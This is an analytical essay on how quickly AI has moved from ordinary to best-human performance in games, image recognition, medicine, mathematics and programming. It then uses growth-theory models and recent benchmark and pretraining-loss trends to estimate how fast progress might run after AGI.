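The first Go program was written in 1968, and programs were better than human beginners by 1987, although *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early years. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. They played only three games, but a version from that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so 2017 is a reasonable date for passing the best human. Going from beginner to best therefore took more than 30 years. AlphaGo first beat a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015, so going from professional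 to best took 19 months. In chess, going from master to best took 23 years.

Other games also took decades. AI Impacts (2020) gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, though the StarCraft figure is for reaching the level of a high-level professional rather than the best player.

### Recognising images and diagnosing disease

AI progressed much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, out of 1,000 categories. Five volunteers tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median accuracy was 81%. The neural network AlexNet reached 84.7% in 2012, above that median but below the best volunteer's 89%. Three years later, another network reached 95.5%, above the 94.9% of a person who had trained for the task. Those three years cover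 less of the human range than the chess figure does, because the trained person had practised on only a few hundred images. Nobody spends a career on ImageNet as people do on chess, so we don't know how well the best human could do.

In medicine there is often no measure of ordinary human performance to start from. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers have tested programs on some tasks only against experts. One such task is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with 14 eye specialists, who on average caught 82% of diseased cases and cleared 95% of healthy ones. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% but cleared only 83.5%, so it raised more false alarms than the specialists did. In late 2016 a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%,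 about as good as the eight specialists in Google's own comparison.

Johnson says this took about ten years, but the dates are 20 years apart. That is a long time for a small improvement, from slightly below a specialist's level to matching it. Google's program used the same kind of neural network as AlexNet, so much of the 20 years was probably spent waiting for a better method.

### Mathematics

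The starting date in mathematics depends on how flexible a program has to be. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved school algebra problems, but only if they were stated in a restricted form of English. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that as recently as 2021 all AI systems struggled with simple grade-school word problems. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 solved 92% of a standard set of them. 2023 is therefore a fair starting date for ordinary school mathematics in ordinary language.

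The next milestone was the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold with language models that read the problems in English and kept to the time limit. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes this as matching the world's best high schoolers, which is slightly generous, since the models solved five of the six problems and a few contestants solved all six. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had earned perfect scores.

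By then AI was solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) lists the early cases. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and on 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But AI wasn't yet reliable at research mathematics. In June the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

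Many of AI's early successes were on problems posed by Paul Erdős, which are an unusual set, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In the autumn AI produced results on the central problems of mathematics. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported. On 6 October the company released results on 372 open problems. One of them ruled out zeros of the Riemann zeta function with a real part above 7/8. The location of the zeros determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every nontrivial zero at exactly 1/2, and on 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had made with Claude.

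His proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how Lean users confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted it.

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years and eight months after GPT-4. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof needed months of expert guidance, while most of the October results took a single prompt each. The October results are therefore better evidence of what AI can do alone. By its own count, OpenAI fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of the roughly 4,000 it had tried. Leech and colleagues put the cost very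 roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a stricter test, with 68 open Erdős problems, $300 of computing for each and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other AIs solved none. Even a low score on this test can show strong ability, because mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems. AI is now at least comparable with the best people at finding proofs. It's much harder to say whether AI matches them at choosing good questions or building theories, because nobody has a score for either.

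### Competitive programming

In competitive programming, AI went from near the middle of the contestants to the top in three years and seven months. DeepMind's AlphaCode, announced in February 2022, ranked near the middle on the programming site Codeforces. That is well above the ordinary level, since most people can't program at all. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had a Codeforces rating that only around 200 people exceeded. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the finals of the ICPC, the leading university contest, where the best human team solved 11.

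The date when AI matches the best humans depends on the type of contest. Two months before the ICPC finals, an OpenAI model finished second to a person in a ten-hour AtCoder contest, where entrants keep improving an approximate answer to one problem.

### Whether the intervals have become shorter

| Field | Ordinary level | Expert level | Best human level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 (beginner) | 1983 | 2006 | 49 years |
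| Go | By 1987 (beginner) | 2015 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | Unknown | 3 years, to a trained person |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None | 2016 | Unknown | 20 years, from just below expert to expert |
| Competitive programming | 2022 (median contestant) | 2024 | 2025 | 3.6 years |
| Mathematics | 2023 | 2025 (Olympiad gold) | 2026 (finding proofs) | 3.7 years |

The two most recent intervals are very short, partly because the table includes only fields where AI has already reached the best human level. A field where AI reached the ordinary level in 1957 had time for an interval of 49 years, but one where it did so in 2022 can be in the table by December 2026 only if its interval was about five years or less. Fiction may be one of the slower fields that are missing. Language models have probably written better stories than most people could since about 2023, and if the best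 novelists are still ahead, that interval is already more than three years long.

Grouping the fields by when AI finished avoids this problem. AI reached the top in Go in 2017 and a specialist's level in detecting retinopathy in 2016, after 20 years or more in each case. It finished in mathematics and programming in 2025 and 2026, after less than four years in each. So the time needed does seem to have fallen, although the recent sample is only two fields, which rely on similar skills.

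Faster growth in computing is one likely reason. Genewein and colleagues use a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year for computing power per dollar, which amounts to about 400-million-fold over the 49 years of the chess record. At the tenfold a year they use for effective compute, the same growth would take less than nine years. The 400-million-fold figure leaves out efficiency gains in chess programs, so the true time would be somewhat longer. Even so, progress that took decades in the past could take years now.

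### From single fields to general ability

Chess, ImageNet and contest programming all have clear scores and are easy for an AI to practise. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, and a computer can check at once who won each one. An AI can now check its own work in mathematics too, if it can write its proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to write the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in September 2026, and 30 hours by November. An AI can't practise running a company or planning a ten-year research programme in this way, because each attempt takes years and people may disagree about whether it worked.

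We also have detailed histories of these fields partly because AI succeeded in them. AI Futures uses similar records to set one parameter of its model, how fast research taste improves. But research taste is more like planning a research programme than playing Go.

Even an accurate interval for a typical field would be too short for full AGI, which requires the slowest ability to reach the best human level too. Suppose that when minimal AGI arrives, 20 abilities are still below that level, and each has a 90% chance of reaching it within three years. The chance that all 20 do so is about 12% (0.9^20) if they are independent, and 90% if they all succeed or fail together.

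The wait needn't be very long in the independent case, however. If each ability has the same chance of getting there every year, the 90% figure means that a single ability has a 50% chance of getting there within about 11 months. The chance that all 20 have got there reaches 50% after about 4.4 years and 90% after 6.8. The wait could be much longer if some ability needs a discovery that nobody knows how to make.

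General-purpose models are a good reason to expect abilities to improve together, because a better training method can improve one model at programming, mathematics and virology at once. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its success didn't help computers play Go. But OpenAI entered the ICPC with general-purpose models that it hadn't trained specifically for the contest. Its o3 model did well on Codeforces and also outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems in their own specialities.

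Benchmark results point the same way, though less strongly than they seem to. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models on a single scale by giving each model m one ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. One number per model can summarise a lot of results, as we would expect if abilities rise together, but any two things that improve over time will look correlated. Two abilities could both rise steadily and still reach the best human level ten years apart, because one has a much higher D. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a set of 16,108 questions with separate difficulty ratings for 18 abilities. Researchers can use it to profile a model's abilities and see whether one that falls behind later catches up, which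 a single number would hide.

The main evidence for independence is that the same model can do very well at one task and poorly at another. AI is proving famous theorems, while agents still do much worse at open-ended research. In the December 2025 AI Futures forecast, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo named two limitations he found especially plausible: difficulty learning continuously on the job and difficulty learning from little data. He thought either could persist or be solved within a few years. Either could hold back many abilities at once, so abilities can be delayed together as well as arrive early together.

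The truth is probably between the two cases. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared obstacle delays every ability past three years, and each ability also has an independent risk of about 5% of being delayed that long. Each ability still has about a 90% chance of reaching the best human level within three years. The number of abilities left also matters, because AI will already have reached that level in some fields, such as proving theorems, before minimal AGI arrives.

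| Abilities still short of the best human level | Chance that all make it in three years, if independent | If half the risk is shared | If they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 32% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 90% |

With 20 abilities left, the chance is still much closer to the independent case when half the risk is shared. With five left, the odds are good in every column. But the last five will probably be the hardest, so a 90% chance for each may be too optimistic. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all five within three years is 17%.

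## Why progress might speed up or slow down after human level

People did most of the work of improving AI in chess, Go and mathematics. An AI that matched people in general could take over much of that work. Progress after human level may be much faster than before, because AI would add research effort, or much slower, because discoveries tend to get harder as the easy ones run out. Growth theory, the branch of economics that studies how research raises productivity, offers a way to work out which effect is larger.

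### Four routes from AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from a median-human AGI to an ASI that outperforms a whole research field. One is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. They estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 45% of that growth comes from algorithms, 38% from increased spending and 17% from cheaper hardware. Spending growth is probably the least sustainable of the three, since no industry can multiply its budget by 2.5 every year for long. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of three.

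MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give higher estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms raise the effective growth to over tenfold a year, and improvements made after the main training, such as tools and better ways of using extra computation to answer a question, raise it to over thirtyfold. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes two years. So even before AI speeds up its own development, the same increase could take from two years to almost five.

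Progress could also come from new methods. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach of training a large network and then freezing it won't reach AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning. Researchers are already working on many of these additions. A complete change of approach is much harder to forecast, because nobody can say when someone will have a new idea or how much it will help.

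Superintelligence could also come from a collective of AGIs that divide up the work, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. But human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and it isn't clear how far a group of copies of one model can get the same benefit.

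The last route is recursive self-improvement, which Genewein and colleagues divide into three mechanisms. AI can write better code and designs for its successors. It can produce data that later models learn from, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess and Go by training on its own games, with no change to its design. Groups of AIs can also specialise, which frees resources for further specialisation. As a human example, they say Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food, even with every physics book available.

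### What many fast copies would add

If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, ten billion copies of an AI could run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Each copy would start with everything the original had learned, and the copies could share what they learned afterwards.

An AI research workforce could grow much faster than a human one. Genewein and colleagues cite a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training a chip researcher takes years, but a company with AI researchers could run 20 times as many within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If it did neither, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would supply an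 18-fold increase in about 15 months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about research as a whole. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. AI's growth hardly affects the total while AI does a small share of the work, but once that share is comparable to the human share, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution.

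More copies don't make each copy smarter, though. They also have to wait for experiments, chemical reactions and factories, which don't speed up when the researchers do. Faster thinking helps with some problems that extra copies can't, since an AI that thinks ten times as fast can finish a long chain of dependent steps sooner. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would fall short of superintelligence. That seems right for work that is mostly thinking, such as mathematics, but less certain for biology.

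### Good's argument and the condition for acceleration

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for a very short gap. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

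An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from Good's premises. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to design, in which case progress would continue but slow down. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* against Good and anyone who thinks fully automating AI research is enough for an explosion.

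A simple model gives the missing condition. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much a given stock of chips can do with it, and let R be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

growth rate of A = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually less than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly discoveries get harder as software improves.

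Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software gets twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for speeding up as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles.

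Under the same formula, the time each doubling takes is proportional to A^(β−λ), where A is the value at the start of that doubling. Since A doubles each time, each doubling takes b = 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The results below assume the first doubling takes four months.

| b | Length of the first five doublings, in months | Total for five (32-fold) | Total for ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
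| 0.7 | 4, 2.8, 2.0, 1.4, 1.0 | 11 months | 13 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 4, 4.8, 5.8, 6.9, 8.3 | 30 months | 104 months |

The fastest case is less than three times as fast as the slowest over five doublings, but eight times as fast over ten. So the value of b matters most if superintelligence is far above human level, and the length of the first doubling matters more if superintelligence is close to human level.

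Growth accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1, but takeoff may not be fast, because how sharply growth accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Since λ is at most 1, a b of 0.7 requires an r of at least 2. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.6, b is only 0.93, and five doublings take about 17 months, compared with 20 without acceleration.

The following example is one way to understand the concern in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Suppose software currently doubles once a year and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.6, five doublings take about 13 months. If research is much harder to do in parallel, with a λ of 0.2, the five doublings take about three years at the same r, because the extra researchers help less at the start and the acceleration is weaker afterwards.

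The model also assumes that AI does every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that better technology has before AI can do that: it gets more research work out of each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The second effect may matter more at first. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, and all the work had to happen in sequence, research could never go more than ten times as fast, however many AIs did the rest.

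### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate r from past data. When software improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must balance the rising difficulty of discoveries, so in the model λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Therefore r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

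Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, measures research effort by the number of human researchers. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power as research effort. They take both software quality and effort to have tripled each year, so their r is exactly 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

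Their calculation depends heavily on how fast algorithms have improved, and the studies they cite give different estimates. The table shows what different estimates would mean, keeping their threefold growth in research effort and assuming a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling of four months.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | r | b | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11 years |
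| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 1.09 | 24 months |
| 3-fold (initial training, an earlier estimate) | 1.0 | 1 | 20 months |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 0.80 | 14 months |

The estimate for small models is the least relevant to a company at the frontier. Under the other three, progress might or might not accelerate, but five doublings would take between one and two years. One reason to prefer the tenfold figure is that it covers more of what AI companies actually improve. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing that much faster, recent software progress is weaker evidence of a high r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in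 2025, is similarly cautious, calling the picture mixed but finding some evidence that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues also adapt the condition to the present, when AI does only part of the research. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each 1% improvement in software raises the index by about 0.065 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, so a 1% improvement in software currently yields about 0.6% more research productivity, less than the 1% the loop needs. They think the effect has been getting stronger, and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

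### Davidson's forecasts of takeoff

Davidson has probably done more than anyone to use these ideas to estimate dates. His 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy is mainly about the run-up to AGI. He examines how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to automate all of them.

His best guess was that training the second AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, but he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. If only human investment drove progress, a simple calculation gave eight years and a more careful model gave 12. Letting AI automate part of the research cut the model's estimate to five. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more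 than 12.5.

The report covers what comes next in much less detail. Davidson defined AGI as AI that does practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and guessed that it would take less than a year to go from there to AI that very significantly surpasses humans at those tasks. His AGI is above Legg's minimal AGI but below full AGI, so his estimate covers part of the three to six years that Legg expects between the two. His main reason for expecting less than a year was that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research by more than ten, when software was already doubling about once a year.

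How much progress that produces depends on λ. If λ is 1, ten times the effort produces ten doublings in the first year, or a thousandfold improvement. If λ is 0.6, it produces about four doublings, or a 16-fold improvement. Davidson had guessed that going from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform 100% would take a 10,000-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, a thousandfold improvement is three quarters of that distance and a 16-fold improvement is less than a third. His one-year forecast therefore looks reasonable if research divides up well. If it doesn't, the forecast looks optimistic unless more than ten times the effort becomes available or the loop accelerates strongly.

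In 2025 Davidson and the economist Tom Houlden simulated AI progress after AI research is fully automated, with the number of chips held fixed. They varied r from 0.4 to 3.6, the initial speed-up from twofold to 32-fold, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in one year.

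The limits are the weakest part of the calculation, because the estimate came from asking people how much more efficient software could become than the brain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the true uncertainty was far larger than the range it used. A wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions, as he accepted, and also on small ones.

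### Whether acceleration could last

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known academic argument against an intelligence explosion. He argues that an explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, an extraordinary claim for which supporters have given too little evidence. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, and physical resources run out. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

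That ideas get harder to find is not enough to refute the feedback argument, because β already represents it. The question is whether β is larger than λ. Moore's law, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, supports the case for acceleration. Since the 1970s, research effort has grown 18-fold, or about four doublings. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of 1.5-fold a year, computing power per dollar doubled about 26 times in 45 years. That implies an r of about 6. The true figure is probably lower, because the count of researchers leaves out other causes of progress, such as better equipment, but it would have to be about a sixth of that estimate to reach 1.

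Steady gains in performance don't settle whether progress will speed up either. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one point each time its software doubles, so exponential progress in software brings only steady progress in ability. If each doubling takes less time than the last, ability still accelerates. But the acceleration lasts only while every extra point remains useful for research and each doubling of software still doubles the research effort.

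Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long the acceleration would last, because r has to fall as software approaches the best possible. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained acceleration of this kind is a strong assumption. This limit rules out infinite intelligence, but getting from human level to superintelligence may take only 10 or 20 doublings. A few years of acceleration could be enough, and Thorstad's argument doesn't establish when it would have to stop.

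Cunningham and colleagues describe how a burst of rapid progress might end early. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient. The burst would then end long before software reached its limits. Some components also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast by using the chip better.

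They also consider an acceleration confined to narrow abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, where a computer can often check the result, but not AI that can run a hospital or judge a novel. If abilities like these depend on data that is hard to collect, AI research could speed up while the abilities still missing from full AGI improve at their usual pace. This would repeat the slow case from the history of single fields, and the last few abilities would determine when full AGI arrives. But the missing abilities could also improve faster if vastly better AI researchers found a way to learn them from much less data.

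### Can clever researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI adds a huge number of researchers but the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets fewer chips for experiments. Those who expect a software intelligence explosion think better researchers could design cleverer experiments, choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually have to be tested at full size, and that these tests take just as long however good the researcher is.

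Economists express this disagreement with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Labour can largely replace computing power if σ is above 1, while each is of little use without the other if σ is below 1. The difference is very large when only one input grows. The table shows total research effort, starting from 1, as labour grows and computing power stays fixed, with the two inputs given equal weight at the start.

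| σ | With 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double total effort. Progress would speed up modestly when AI took over the research, then slow again as discoveries got harder. For an explosion to happen with σ below 1, software would have to make further progress easier, so that even a constant number of human researchers would produce one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible.

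They tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If firms responded by using far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably good substitutes. The data show that firms did respond this way, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

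But the models grew as well, so a realistic experiment needed more computing power each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a firm can run near the size of its largest model. In this version, the cost of an experiment rose faster than the cost of a researcher, but firms kept paying for experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

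Neither result deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. For the second estimate, Whitfill and Wu took one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the data contain no real variation in the input they were trying to study. The first estimate can't simply be right either, because if raw computing power were the correct measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

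The second version also includes a possible way round the bottleneck. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This ability would change the condition for an explosion if it kept improving, but not if it stayed fixed. So the dispute may depend less on the number of AI researchers than on whether they become better than people at learning from small experiments.

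Better evidence shouldn't be very hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measure the effect, or use AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. Failing that, they could ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Feedback through chips and money

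A shortage of chips would be a much weaker objection if AI also helped to make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* compares three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps to produce more chips. It gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with better odds are also slower, because factories take years to build.

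Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one area of research makes other areas more productive, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of discovery. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model still reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

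A real economy can't grow infinitely, so the six years aren't a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. The simulation shows that a modest amount of automation outside software could turn a weak feedback loop into a strong one. Davidson and colleagues find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over additional tasks fast enough. The financial part of the loop can also start before AI changes the whole economy, because an AI company can spend growing revenue on more chips straight away. If labour can't replace experiments, those purchases would determine the pace of progress, and the gap after AGI would depend largely on how fast the chip industry can expand.

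## How fast AI is now improving and how much of that is due to AI

AI companies already use AI in their own research, so the feedback that growth theory describes should be starting to show in their results. Detecting it requires measuring how much faster AI is improving than before, then estimating how much of the difference comes from AI's own work rather than from more chips, more staff or a good idea.

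### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering. METR's researchers estimate how long each one takes a skilled person, then have AI agents attempt it. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. That is how long the tasks would take a person, and the model may have needed far less time.

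METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Using METR's later data, the essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration on the same measure, 40% from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Over three years, time horizons would become about 150 times as long if they doubled every five months, and about 1,250 times as long if they doubled every 3.5 months.

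Even a precise trend would be hard to turn into a date for any milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain why AI Futures now relies less on time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether time horizons should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute grows. One reason they might is that a person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so at some point an AI's time horizon might jump with little improvement in its underlying skills.

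### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on many benchmarks, so it depends less on any one kind of task than time horizons do. Epoch AI found that the best score started to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

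The records set in autumn 2026 are above that trend. In Epoch AI's list, Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153 in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The record rose by 21 points in a year, 50% faster than the trend.

That suggests a new trend but doesn't establish one. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for one record holder, GPT-5.3 Codex, is 153.7 to 159.7, and six points is about five months of progress at the usual rate. Any period that ends with an unusually strong release will also look fast.

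Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of ability and found that three had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth followed a single straight line. It came from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies may not have aimed their recent training at such conditions. If that's right, some of the acceleration on other tests reflects what companies chose to train for, and it may not extend to every ability that full AGI needs.

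### Pretraining loss

Companies have another measure of progress that doesn't run out when models answer every question correctly. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text. The pretraining loss is its average error:

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

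In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further increase in computing power reduces loss by less.

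AI as a whole isn't improving seven times as fast, though. The ratio is so high partly because OpenAI's earlier pretraining progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became much more capable in those years, but nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

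In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw attributes the sudden change in 2026 to OpenAI catching up. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that was already available for a larger model. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, ordinary human work explains most of the change, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up.

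The data has problems too. OpenAI says its sample of unseen code is small. Its models don't all divide text into tokens the same way, which can change the loss per token even if a model is no better at prediction. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

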